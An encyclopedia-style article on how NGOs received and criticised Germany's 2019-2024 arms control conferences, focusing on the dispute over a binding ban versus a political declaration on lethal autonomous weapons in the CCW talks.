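# Civil society reception and criticism of Germany's "Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control" conferences

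## The conferences and Germany's position on autonomous weapons

"Capturing Technology. Rethinking Arms Control" is a series of conferences on new military technology that the German Foreign Office held in 2019, 2020 and 2024. The ministry invited diplomats, researchers and people from industry to discuss how arms control could keep up with weapons not anticipated in older treaties. Autonomous weapons were only one of the subjects, and the first conference also covered missiles, cyberattacks and biotechnology. But the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that campaign against "killer robots" cared most about autonomous weapons, because German governments had promised to work for a ban while their diplomats were proposing a declaration with no legal force.

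### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its sensors and software pick the target and decide when to fire, as a human pilot does with a remote-controlled drone. The Bundesakademie für Sicherheitspolitik (2018), the German government's academy for security policy, explained the idea using the military "targeting cycle", whose six stages are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A fully autonomous weapon would complete the whole cycle without human control or supervision. The most important stages in law and ethics are choosing a target and attacking it, which the International Committee of the Red Cross calls the "critical functions".

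Governments and campaigners disagree about how broad this category is. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of NGOs co-founded by Human Rights Watch and formerly called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wants a treaty to cover every weapon that applies force based on sensor inputs rather than an immediate human command. According to its *Our policies*, it would ban those that do not allow meaningful human control and all those that use sensors to target people, and would regulate the rest.

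The German government defined autonomous weapons much more narrowly. Answering questions from Green members of parliament in the Bundestag's *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018), it limited the term to conceivable future weapons that would give humans no control over decisions of life and death. It left out mine clearance, bomb disposal and protective systems with some autonomous functions, and added that the German armed forces owned no autonomous or even partly autonomous weapons. A ban based on this definition would not have required them to give up any weapons they had.

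The international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty against weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The CCW consists of a general agreement and separate protocols on particular weapons. One protocol, from the mid-1990s, prohibits blinding lasers. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons take it as their model because it was preventive. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the member states agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons. Germany chaired the 2015 and 2016 meetings. At the end of 2016, a review conference set up a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) sets out the group's mandate. The group began its talks in November 2017.

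The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no participating state objects. The GGE's agenda for 2022, which appears at the top of a working paper by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022), provides for elaborating measures "by consensus". One government can therefore block a treaty text or the decision to begin negotiating one, even against a large majority. It can also demand weaker wording in exchange for not objecting.

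Ray Acheson, who followed the first GGE session for the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, reported that most states thought a legally binding instrument was the best option and that at least 20 wanted a prohibition. Acheson (2017) also noted in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* that Israel, Russia, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States opposed a ban. A year later, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States said they would not support negotiations on a new treaty. Human Rights Watch (2022) told the CCW's annual meeting that a handful of major military powers had repeatedly blocked such proposals.

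The rule applies only within the CCW. States that want a treaty can negotiate one elsewhere, as they did on anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but the states most likely to build autonomous weapons may not take part. Germany has stayed with the Geneva process, and in November 2024 it still described the GGE as "the key international forum" for the issue (Germany 2024).

A separate dispute concerns what the talks should produce. A ban treaty would legally bind the states that join it to do without autonomous weapons. A political declaration is a joint statement of intent that is not legally binding. Governments can agree on a declaration more quickly because it needs no ratification, and some that would refuse a treaty will sign a declaration. Within the CCW, however, a declaration by all member states requires consensus, as a treaty does.

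### "Ächtung": what German governments promised

In their 2013 coalition agreement, the governing parties, the conservative CDU and CSU and the Social Democratic SPD, pledged to work for a "völkerrechtliche Ächtung" (an *Ächtung* under international law) of fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from people. The same parties renewed the commitment in a new agreement, which the federal government published in March 2018 (Bundesregierung, 2018). They rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and added, "Wir wollen sie weltweit ächten" (we want a worldwide *Ächtung* of them). The new wording included "worldwide" but no longer referred to international law.

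*Ächtung* originally meant declaring a person an outlaw. In modern German it can mean either a legal prohibition or a public condemnation that makes a practice disreputable without any treaty. English translations differ. Euronews (2019) wrote that the coalition accords had twice endorsed a "ban", whereas the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, used "proscribed" in its *Débat en Allemagne et en Europe sur les « robots tueurs »*. The 2018 agreement offers some support for the looser reading. Immediately before the passage on autonomous weapons, the parties used the same verb for explosive weapons in densely populated areas. They wanted the use of these weapons "in aller Deutlichkeit geächtet" (condemned or outlawed in the clearest terms), a phrase that suits a denunciation at least as well as a treaty clause.

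The government's later usage, however, suggests that *Ächtung* meant more than a political declaration. In its answer to the Greens in July 2018, it called the *Ächtung* of lethal autonomous weapons its goal, said that the positions of the CCW states put an international *Ächtung* out of reach for the time being, and presented a political declaration as a first step towards it. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Forum on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020) gives the aim in English as a "global ban". Campaigners who took the word as a promise of binding law therefore read it much as the government did, even though neither coalition agreement mentions a treaty.

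The Greens asked the German government whether it planned a national law against autonomous weapons, and it said no. They also asked whether it would press for a mandate to negotiate a ban convention from 2019. The government did not say yes or no, but referred them to what it had said about its joint proposal with France.

Two months later, Foreign Minister Heiko Maas, a Social Democrat, used far bolder language. He appealed to other governments at the UN General Assembly on 28 September 2018 to back "our initiative to ban fully autonomous weapons" while there was still time (Maas, 2018, *Speech by Foreign Minister Maas at the general debate*). But Germany had no proposal for a ban treaty. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in *UN head calls for a ban* (2018) that German officials later explained that the government was not pursuing a ban at that time. Together with France, it sought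 a declaration on human control "as a first step".

### The Franco-German proposal

France and Germany had submitted that proposal to the GGE in November 2017. It centred on a political declaration in which the CCW states would affirm the principle of effective human control over all future lethal autonomous weapons. Transparency measures would build on the declaration, a scientific advisory body within the CCW would keep governments informed about the technology, and a military code of conduct would follow as a further step. The two governments supported parts of the package for years. In a working paper circulated by the United Nations (2021), they again called for a committee of technical experts.

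In its answer to parliament, the German government said the paper had a "Brückenfunktion" (bridging function) between states that wanted a ban treaty and states that wanted no new rules. The government feared that hardened positions would bring the talks to a standstill. A declaration offered supporters of a ban a written principle they might later build on, and called on opponents to affirm human control without accepting a legal duty.

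The proposal's main attraction was that it looked attainable, but it did not command consensus either. At the 2017 session, Japan called the paper "persuasive and valuable", Switzerland supported a declaration in principle, and Italy thought the idea merited consideration. Brazil preferred a binding instrument but did not rule out a declaration. Support was lacking on both sides of the debate, however. According to Acheson, the United States did not support a declaration. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, held that voluntary measures could not substitute for a binding instrument, while China rejected both a declaration and a code of conduct and Russia opposed any concrete result, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 5*.

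The government described the paper's reception more favourably, telling parliament in July 2018 that the other states had received it "with interest" and that its options were so far the only concrete suggestions for the group's work in 2019. By October they were no longer the only ones, because Austria, Brazil and Chile had proposed that the CCW negotiate a legally binding obligation to ensure human control.

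Germany's own army had no such weapons to protect. To explain the government's course, ECFR's 2018 analysis points to several conflicting interests, which led to "a position aimed at pleasing everyone". The German public was uneasy about military matters, and the coalition agreement reflected that. The government also wanted Germany to lead in artificial intelligence, which has civilian and military uses, and may have been wary of limiting its options early. It also wanted a common position with France, which was unwilling to support a full ban.

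Frank Sauer, an expert on autonomous weapons who had attended the Geneva talks with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told ECFR that a declaration was a good first step, but he worried that some governments would sign up in order to make it the last one. The German case for the declaration depends on whether it would create momentum for the *Ächtung* or let reluctant states say that the matter is settled. The proposal contained no mechanism that would have forced states to move from the declaration to a treaty.

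### The conference of 15 March 2019

The first conference took place in Berlin on 15 March 2019, shortly before another round of the Geneva talks. About 450 experts, politicians and diplomats attended, according to the German international broadcaster DW (2019). Much of the immediate news coverage concerned the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty rather than autonomous weapons. The United States had announced a month earlier that it would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations. *Europeans urge Russia to return to arms control treaty*, an Associated Press report carried by Fox News, led with an appeal by Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands for Moscow to comply.

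Maas opened with the German chemist Fritz Haber, whose work on ammonia made mass-produced fertiliser possible and who then helped the German army to use poison gas in the First World War. States prohibited gas weapons only in 1925, after tens of thousands of soldiers had died. Maas wanted rules for the new technologies to come earlier than that, though he also said that a high-tech exporting country could not aim to stifle technical development. He proposed work in four areas:

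- **Autonomous weapons:** international rules built on the principle of effective human control.
- **Missiles:** an international dialogue on fast, manoeuvrable missiles and their spread, with the experts at the conference as its possible backbone.
- **Cyberspace:** common norms of behaviour, starting where all states have an interest in protection, such as trade, banking and aviation.
- **Biotechnology:** a permanent body of scientists under the Biological Weapons Convention to warn governments about misuse.

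In *Speech by Federal Foreign Minister Heiko Maas*, Maas (2019) called killer robots an attack on human dignity and a red line, and warned of "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict on their own. His request was more cautious than this language. Germany wanted to enshrine human control over all lethal weapons internationally, thereby "taking a major step towards the global prohibition of fully autonomous weapons". Prohibition was the goal, but the speech gave no date for it and made no commitment to open treaty negotiations.

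Reports differed on what Maas was seeking. *Germany Seeks Control for New Weapons*, a short report by Partan for the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group, summarised the first point as a call for "creating rules to ban fully autonomous weapons systems". Euronews reported that Maas was pushing a non-binding declaration rather than a global ban, given opposition from the United States, Russia and China. Partan's summary captures the stated aim, while Euronews describes what German diplomats were proposing in Geneva. Campaigners were objecting to that proposal when they urged Maas that month to seek a treaty.

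The conference also produced a joint political declaration by Maas and his colleagues Margot Wallström of Sweden and Stef Blok of the Netherlands, separate from the one that France and Germany wanted from the CCW. The three ministers pledged to strengthen existing biological, chemical, conventional and nuclear arms control, according to InDepthNews' *Germany Backs UN Chief in Countering Autonomous Weapons*. The Security and Human Rights Monitor reported that they also stressed the need to analyse the possible harms and benefits of new technologies. The Reuters account in the Cyprus Mail's *World must keep lethal weapons under human control, Germany says* describes a vow to work against weapons proliferation. None of these general arms control pledges is a promise to ban autonomous weapons.

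The choice of partners made such a promise unlikely. In the 2017 talks, the Netherlands had argued that there was no need to ban autonomous weapons that remained under meaningful human control, broadly defined, and Sweden had favoured national legal reviews of new weapons. Maas said the text was meant to put arms control and new technologies on the international agenda.

The second conference, on 5 and 6 November 2020, was about advancing international talks on arms control for new technologies. The third, on 28 June 2024, was about artificial intelligence and weapons of mass destruction, as announced in the German Federal Foreign Office's *Rethinking Arms Control* (2024).

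## Public appeals by campaigners in March 2019

### The letter to Maas

On 10 March 2019, five days before Heiko Maas opened the first conference, twelve organisations urged him to use it to change policy. Thomas Küchenmeister, head of the Berlin NGO Facing Finance, sent their letter as spokesman for Stop Killer Robots in Deutschland (2019), the German arm of the international campaign. Few of the signatories worked mainly on weapons. They included the Protestant aid agency Brot für die Welt, the Catholic aid agency Misereor, Greenpeace, Oxfam, Urgewald and terre des hommes. Human Rights Watch's German office, the peace society DFG-VK, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, the Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) also signed, with the physicist Jürgen Altmann signing for ICRAC.

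The signatories first welcomed the promise of an *Ächtung* in the coalition agreements, the German military cyber command's announcement that it would acquire no autonomous weapons, and the long-term aim of Maas's party colleagues in parliament to call for a ban under international law. Their case against the weapons was mostly legal. A machine would have to tell civilians from combatants and weigh the expected military advantage of an attack against possible civilian deaths, and the law holds members of the armed forces responsible for obeying it at all times. The signatories thought a robot could hardly meet these requirements.

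The signatories criticised Germany for joining France in proposing only a non-binding declaration, which they called a "significant contradiction" of the coalition agreement. Germany supported neither the preventive ban that 28 member states of the CCW wanted nor the demand of a large majority to negotiate some form of regulation. The signatories argued that this too broke the agreement, because the coalition parties had promised an *Ächtung* under international law.

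That promise comes from the 2013 agreement, so the signatories were holding the government to wording that the parties had replaced in 2018. The government presented the declaration as coming before an *Ächtung*, so a minister could also answer that the two do not contradict each other. The second complaint is harder to answer, because Germany could have proposed a declaration and also backed treaty negotiations, though this might have weakened its role as a go-between.

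The signatories asked Maas for a "Neuorientierung" (reorientation) of disarmament policy at the conference. They wanted Germany to argue in Geneva for a binding ban on autonomous weapons or demand negotiations on one. They also wanted a national moratorium on these weapons until a binding international instrument existed.

The moratorium was the only request that Germany could have met without another state's consent. It would have changed little at first, because the armed forces had no such weapons under the government's narrow definition. It might have mattered more for future projects. The signatories were worried about joint work with France, where companies were already testing drone swarms to support a planned combat aircraft. But the government had told parliament in 2018 that it planned no national law, and Maas's party governed in coalition. In September, Küchenmeister acknowledged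 in the political monthly Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2019) that a moratorium would need the agreement of the CDU and CSU, which in his view regarded autonomous weapons as a normal step in military technology.

### Human Rights Watch and the conference

On 14 March, the day before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2019) went further than the letter, in which twelve organisations had asked Germany to argue for a treaty inside the Geneva talks. Human Rights Watch called on Germany to open treaty negotiations with "like-minded countries", concluding that "a new avenue" was urgently needed because Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States would not support such negotiations. This pointed towards a treaty that those four governments could not veto, and a break with the Geneva forum to which German diplomacy was committed.

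Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the international campaign, attended the conference with German campaigners. Reuters and DW both quoted her that day as saying that measures short of a ban treaty would be "insufficient". The quote came from the previous day's release, though readers could take it for her response to Maas.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020), which Wareham signed, later said that Maas had called for new rules on autonomous weapons but "did not explicitly propose negotiations on a new ban treaty", which is a fair account of his speech. The campaign was less careful with the coalition agreements, which it described as committing Germany to work for a new treaty, although neither agreement contains the word "treaty". It also recorded that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, directly called for a ban at the conference,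 repeating Secretary-General António Guterres's appeal to prohibit the weapons.

The letter and the release are good evidence of what campaigners wanted from Germany, but not of the conference's effects, because both came before it. The later verdict is not evidence of those effects either, because it only compares Maas's words with the demand. The campaign was already interested in Germany before the conference. Its steering committee had decided in December 2018 to hold a global meeting in Berlin, partly because German NGOs were keen and partly because it saw a chance that the government would take the lead.

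### The Berlin protest

Two days before the meeting began, the DFG-VK announced that it was joining the international campaign. Maas had defended the declaration as a first step that would bring in states opposed to a ban. In DFG-VK's *Killer Roboter stoppen!* (2019), its representative Marius Pletsch replied that the first step risked being the last, and that the German position might even be counterproductive.

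On 21 March campaigners in boiler suits gathered at the Brandenburg Gate with a life-sized robot, David Wreckham. Küchenmeister then chaired a press conference with Wareham, the roboticist Noel Sharkey of ICRAC and Jody Williams, who won the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against landmines. About 200 people came to a public event that evening. Reuters reported that activists from over 100 groups had gathered in the city, but the whole coalition had roughly that many groups. The campaign counted nearly 100 participants at the two-day strategy meeting that followed.

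The speakers appealed to Germany's idea of itself as a leader on arms control. "You cannot lead from the rear," Williams said (Shalal, *Germany urged to champion global treaty to ban 'killer robots'*). Sharkey predicted that the rest of Europe would soon follow if Germany backed a ban, but there was little evidence for this. Austria had already proposed a binding instrument with Brazil and Chile, yet in November 2019 Human Rights Watch (2019) named ten European countries, including Germany, that were not working for new international law. Germany has more influence than Austria, but its closest partner, France, did not want a full ban.

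### "Perfect cover" or a way to keep talking

The campaigners' argument against the declaration runs in four steps:

1. A declaration binds nobody, so a government can sign it and go on developing the weapons.
2. It therefore helps the opponents of a ban. Sharkey called such declarations "perfect cover" for them, as reported in DW's *Resistance to killer robots growing* (2019), which listed Russia, Israel and the United States among the opponents.
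3. It is unlikely to achieve its own purpose, which is to draw those same states into an *Ächtung*.
4. Germany should therefore stop waiting for them and negotiate a treaty with the states that want one, as governments did with landmines and cluster munitions.

According to DW, the government said it favoured a ban in principle but had chosen the weaker text to stay in dialogue with countries such as the United States, which a demand for a treaty might alienate. Williams thought the United States would never support a ban, however long others waited.

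Nobody disputed the first step. The third has the best evidence, because the United States, China and Russia had all declined to back the weaker text in 2017. This record weakens the government's case, but it also weakens the "cover" argument, since states that stood to benefit from a declaration might have been expected to welcome it. Perhaps they did not need it while the consensus rule protected them. A proposal can also provide cover without being adopted, if it lets governments say that talks on something milder are continuing.

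The United States was already taking part in the same talks as 28 states that demanded a ban, and it had not walked out, so a German demand seems unlikely to have ended the dialogue. Germany would instead have risked its usefulness as a mediator, which mattered only if mediation had a chance of success. Neither side could show how the United States would have responded if Germany had pressed for a treaty.

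Christian Mölling, research director of the German Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, submitted a statement to a Bundestag subcommittee that November, *LAWS Verbotsprozess und sicherheitspolitische Implikationen* (Mölling, 2019). He warned that the norm against autonomous weapons would suffer if years of talks produced only a declaration of intent, which supports the campaigners' criticism. He thought it would suffer equally if only a few smaller states ratified a treaty and the countries leading the technology stayed out, a risk that applies to the campaigners' own proposal.

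### Does the landmine precedent carry over?

Human Rights Watch responded to the second danger by citing the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Willing governments negotiated these outside the CCW after it had failed to stop the harm from those weapons. Germany helped negotiate both treaties and signed them. Wareham called them "enormously effective without the signature of some major powers", and she expected a new treaty to "stigmatize" the removal of human control. On this view, a treaty also influences states that never join, by making the weapon disreputable.

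Germany had twice joined a treaty made outside the CCW, so the precedent holds for procedure. It is much less certain that a treaty on autonomous weapons would have a similar effect on states outside it.

One difficulty is that autonomy is a function rather than an object like a landmine. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, his own statement to the subcommittee, Sauer (2019) explained that almost every future weapon will perform some functions autonomously, possibly including choosing and attacking targets, and that nobody will be able to tell from the outside how autonomous it is. Armed forces can also convert older equipment, as the United States had demonstrated with speedboats and combat aircraft. Stigma depends on outsiders recognising a violation, and although they can identify a mine in the ground, a drone strike may look the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

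The other difficulty is that autonomy is militarily useful. Sauer said it offers weapons that keep working when communications fail, swarms that overwhelm defences and, above all, less time between finding a target and attacking it. A state that gives up these advantages has to worry about an enemy that has not. Mölling therefore thought even Germany would have to develop some of the technology, if only to judge what others were building. He also expected a narrow ban to speed up work on weapons just below the prohibited threshold.

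The comparison with landmines partly favors the campaigners. Sauer thought the risks of widespread, unregulated autonomy, including battles that escalate at machine speed before anyone can intervene, were grave enough to offset its military advantages. Major powers have reason to fear such escalation for their own sake, which was hardly true of landmines, and this gives them a motive to accept limits. They might still prefer limits agreed with their rivals to a treaty their rivals ignore.

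In Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik, Küchenmeister conceded that binding, comprehensive arms control was all but impossible because civilian companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop much of the necessary technology. He still hoped Germany would lead efforts to agree a treaty outside the UN, at first without the big AI states if necessary. Leaving those states out would remove their veto but would not address the dual-use problem he had described.

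### What the polls measured

Campaigners also argued that the German public was on their side. Their main evidence was a survey of 18,795 adults in 26 countries that the polling company Ipsos conducted for Human Rights Watch in late 2018. Overall, 61% opposed using lethal autonomous weapons in war and 22% supported it. In Germany, 72% were opposed, 14% were in favour and 14% were unsure.

For *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of...* (2019), Ipsos gave online respondents a description of weapons that select and attack targets independently, unlike present-day drones, and asked how they felt about the use of such weapons in war. It did not ask about a treaty, a declaration or German diplomacy. In January 2019 Human Rights Watch (2019) opened its announcement by saying that people opposed the "development" of the weapons, although Ipsos had asked about their use.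 Human Rights Watch also said that 77% of German opponents thought the weapons would cross a moral line, but the table published by Ipsos gives 70% for Germany and 77% for Great Britain.

The German sample was 1,002 people aged 16 to 64 from an online panel. Ipsos estimated the uncertainty for a sample of that size at about five percentage points either way, after adjusting for weighting. The 72% opposed would still be a majority if the figure were five points too high, but the seven-point rise in German opposition since 2017 is weaker evidence of a real change.

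A second poll for the campaign addressed the political question more directly. In October 2019, YouGov asked 2,047 people in Germany whether their country should work towards an international ban, and 69% said yes. German campaigners could therefore fairly claim majority support for their goal. But YouGov did not ask respondents to choose between a declaration that the United States might sign and a treaty that it would not, which was the choice Maas and his critics disagreed about.

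Opinions on an unfamiliar subject also depend on what people have in mind when they answer. In an experiment in Germany, the United States, Brazil and China, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found that information about targeting risks influenced support in similar ways in all four countries (*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*). *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of nine countries, including Germany, that asked how appropriate people found six military uses of AI. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated lowest in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. The question described a defence system, and people answered after almost four years of full-scale war in Ukraine, so the result does not overturn the earlier polls.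 It does suggest that the large majorities of 2018 and 2019 depended partly on the kind of weapon the pollsters described.

### Support from industry and computer scientists

The campaigners also had less predictable allies. In February 2019 the Federation of German Industries (BDI), whose members include arms manufacturers such as Rheinmetall, urged the government in a position paper on AI and security to work for a binding treaty against autonomous weapons. The German Informatics Society, an association of some 20,000 computer scientists, called for a legally binding ban the same month. Wareham and Küchenmeister met representatives of both organisations in Berlin.

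The BDI's position made it harder to explain German caution as simple deference to the arms industry. However, how much a ban would restrict the industry depended on how the banned weapons were defined. A company can support a ban on weapons entirely beyond human control and still sell weapons with many autonomous functions, and DW reported that German manufacturers had promoted such products at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi that February. Küchenmeister welcomed the BDI's call but still considered industrial policy one reason for Germany's restraint, citing the country's joint projects with France.

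## Accounts of Germany's conduct in the talks, 2019-2020

### A campaigner's report from Geneva

Marius Pletsch had warned in March 2019 that the declaration might be both the first step and the last. That August, he sat in on the GGE's session for the DFG-VK, which had never attended a CCW meeting before. His account appeared in October in the magazine of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (2019), an anti-militarist research association in Tübingen.

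The delegates had met to agree on the group's annual report, and they argued mostly over words and punctuation. According to Pletsch, the United States made clear that it would not support a report that explicitly mentioned human control, and the references were removed. Russia wanted as little meeting time as possible. It had pressed for fewer days the year before, which left the group with seven in 2019. The extra informal meetings had no interpreters and strained the budgets of small states. Russia proposed a total of 20 days for the next two years, while most delegations wanted 30. The delegates left the decision to the CCW's annual meeting in November.

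None of this was Germany's doing, and the article's title blames the United States and Russia. Pletsch criticises his own government later, under the heading "in der Öffentlichkeit hui, in den Gesprächen pfui?" (roughly, splendid in public, shabby in the talks?). He wrote that the government, and Maas in particular, liked to be seen leading the movement in public but slowed progress in Geneva. By his account, German delegates made few substantive contributions. They either sought a weak consensus or stressed the technology's possible benefits, and they argued for keeping a passage he thought was full of techno-optimism. Meanwhile, the delegations had weakened or deleted wording that might have led towards a mandate to negotiate. Susanne Baumann, the Foreign Office's disarmament commissioner, nevertheless welcomed the "strong" result on Twitter.

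Some of Pletsch's account is easy to check. The principles that the CCW adopted that November refer to "human-machine interaction" where campaigners would have written "human control", and the member states settled on ten days of talks for 2020 and a tentative ten to twenty for 2021. His description of the German delegation is harder to confirm, because he quoted no German diplomat and did not identify the optimistic passage. He also attended as a campaigner for a ban and had published his view of German policy five months earlier. He observed the delegation's reticence and interpreted it as "braking", but a delegation trying to mediate between the United States and Austria might well have kept quiet and looked for weak wording too.

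The physicist Jürgen Altmann took a similar view in November, telling a Bundestag subcommittee in his *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (2019) that Germany was behaving inconsistently. He said that thirty countries now supported a ban, including Austria as the only EU member, while Germany preferred better national legal reviews of new weapons or a political declaration. He could not tell which initiative Maas had meant when asking the UN General Assembly to support one. But Altmann had signed the March letter to Maas on behalf of ICRAC, so his agreement with Pletsch is not independent confirmation. The international Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was less critical of Germany. Its *Alarm bells ring on killer robots* (2019) blamed the lack of progress on "a handful of military powers, most notably Russia" and did not mention Germany.

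Pletsch argued that the government either wanted the *Ächtung* and had to admit that the United States and Russia would never allow one in the CCW, or was not serious about its own goal. He overlooked a third possibility, that it wanted a ban but saw little use in one without the military powers. Rubner defended roughly this position in *Diplomats vs. Robots* (2020). He argued that states accept non-binding rules more readily because they can depart from them if circumstances change, and that such rules may later grow into a treaty or customary law. He noted that the convention on cluster munitions has 110 parties, but that the main producers and users have stayed out. The Greens and the Left Party disagreed and wanted a treaty outside the CCW if necessary, but the Bundestag had rejected their proposals earlier that year. Rubner's argument works only if the non-binding text has some content,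 and Pletsch had watched delegates remove content from the text under negotiation.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

Pletsch suspected that Germany's definition of autonomous weapons was one reason for its caution. The dispute over the definition affects weapons such as a drone that soldiers load with a list of tank types and send to an area to find and attack anything that matches. Nobody approves the individual attack, so the drone is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. But if a weapon counts as autonomous only when it can reason, learn and be aware of itself, the drone is merely automated, and a ban using that definition would not cover it.

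Germany's April 2018 paper for the GGE largely supports Pletsch. In the passage that Altmann reproduced for the Bundestag, Germany called the ability to learn and develop self-awareness an indispensable attribute of autonomy. It rejected only weapons designed primarily to harm human beings. That would also exempt the drone, because its targets are tanks, even though tanks have crews.

In his summary, Pletsch wrote that Germany understood an autonomous system as one that could respond to a changing situation without relying on given "Ziele", which can mean either goals or targets. The English paper uses "pre-defined goals". A list of tank types is not quite a goal, but a drone working through such a list is pursuing a goal that someone else has set, so it is not autonomous by that wording either.

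"Self-awareness" may also be a less demanding requirement than critics assumed. The defence ministry's 2014 definition, which Altmann confirmed was still in force in October 2019, calls for a system that perceives its "inner state", and many machines already monitor their own condition. But the definition also requires the system to learn, which alone would exclude the drone. Altmann's main objection was that armed forces could field many of these simpler weapons within five to ten years, and that they were the weapons most in need of a ban.

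Simple autonomous weapons already existed. *Stepping back from the brink* (Sauer, 2021) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area and attacks radar signals without human supervision. Altmann preferred the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition, which would include such weapons, and he accepted that a ban using it would need explicit exceptions for short-range defence systems.

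The German definition was convenient for the armed forces, which had no autonomous weapons by this standard. It was so strict that hardly any army could have owned one. According to Pletsch, the definition also made Europe's planned combat aircraft and battle tank look harmless, although both are meant to fight alongside uncrewed systems.

This shows whom the definition suited, but not why German officials chose it. Other governments used similar definitions. Reaching Critical Will reported that China's 2018 list of essential features included total autonomy, the impossibility of stopping the weapon and a capacity to evolve. An EU statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, also excluded automated systems. In 2021 Germany supported a French definition under which, according to the Berlin think tank SWP, a fully autonomous weapon must be able to modify its strategic mission as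 well as select and attack targets. The two governments wanted to ban that entire category, which would still exclude the drone with its list of tanks.

### From a declaration to eleven principles

Pletsch also noticed that Germany no longer seemed to be pushing hard for the political declaration, which he would have welcomed. But on 26 September 2019, the foreign ministers of France, Germany and dozens of other countries endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons at a meeting of the Alliance for Multilateralism in New York. Mary Wareham, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2019), called it "yet another step" towards an inevitable treaty and said that leaders who were serious should open negotiations.

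The ministers wanted future weapons with autonomous functions to be "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control". The original Franco-German proposal had centred on control by a person, which is not the same as control by a state. In the rest of their declaration, the ministers attached eleven guiding principles from the GGE and encouraged states to apply and develop them. Richard Moyes, who wrote *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) for Article 36, a British NGO that scrutinises weapons, thought this was a relabelling. In his view, it let France and Germany say they had produced the declaration they had promised, although the text of the principles had not changed.

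The CCW's member states adopted the same principles on 15 November. The GGE had agreed on ten "possible" principles in 2018, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, and in 2019 it dropped the word "possible" and added one on human-machine interaction. Under the principles:

- international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems;
- humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines;
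- human-machine interaction should ensure that any use of the weapons is lawful;
- states must review the legality of new weapons and should consider risks such as hacking and acquisition by terrorists;
- policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

Maas announced "a big step closer to our goal" of a worldwide ban and a broad consensus on "red lines", but added that the goal was still far from achieved. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019) also described the principles as "the first politically binding regulations" and credited many of them to the Franco-German draft declaration. By April 2020 the Office had dropped "politically" and was calling them "binding".

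The eleven principles are not legally binding, and the "red lines" are hard to find in them. None prohibits a weapon, and the states adopted them all "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". "Politically binding" can mean that governments are expected to keep their word, but the text contains few commitments they could break. Moyes pointed out that nobody in the talks had denied that humanitarian law applied to these weapons. He found the new principle on human-machine interaction useful, but only as a placeholder for more substantial work.

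The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) was more positive and welcomed both the year's progress and the additional principle. The November meeting also gave the GGE something to produce for the first time, as Sauer notes. The Foreign Office overstated even this result, reporting that the states had agreed to draft a normative framework by 2021, when the mandate covered only "aspects of" such a framework. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the goal "convoluted and ambiguous" and thought diplomacy was moving "at a snail's pace".

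### The Berlin Forum of April 2020

Germany next invited governments and NGOs to discuss the principles at a separate event, the Berlin Forum, held online on 1 and 2 April 2020. More than 300 people from 70 countries registered, according to *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany’s online forum* (Geyer and Acheson, 2020). Maas opened the forum by calling life-and-death decisions by machines "a red line we should never cross".

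The speakers disagreed about what should follow from that. Karl Chang of the US Department of Defense opposed a new standard of human control. David Walker, a British officer, saw no gap in the law and argued that a treaty would mean "applying prohibitions to a concept". Bonnie Docherty, a Human Rights Watch researcher who also teaches at Harvard, set out the elements of the treaty that the international campaign wanted. Alessandro Candeas of Brazil wanted to negotiate a binding protocol but accepted that political declarations could be intermediate steps, which was close to the German argument.

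The GGE's new chair, Janis Karklins of Latvia, had asked governments to report how they were putting the guiding principles into practice at home. Pamela Moraga of Chile objected that the principles were a lowest common denominator meant to guide the group's work, and that his approach risked turning them into an end in themselves. It would also tilt the debate towards the states developing autonomous weapons, since they would have the most practice to report. Her objection also applied to Germany, because one of the Foreign Office's stated aims for the forum was to make the principles more concrete.

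NGOs nevertheless liked the event. Geyer and Acheson, reporting for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, criticised an all-male panel and its narrow legal and technical focus, but thought the forum had kept up momentum at an uncertain time. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Diplomacy Keeps Pressure on Killer Robots Challenge* (2020) praised such initiatives for helping to lay the "collective groundwork" for a treaty. It agreed with Maas about the red line and repeated that a ban treaty was the only logical way to hold it.

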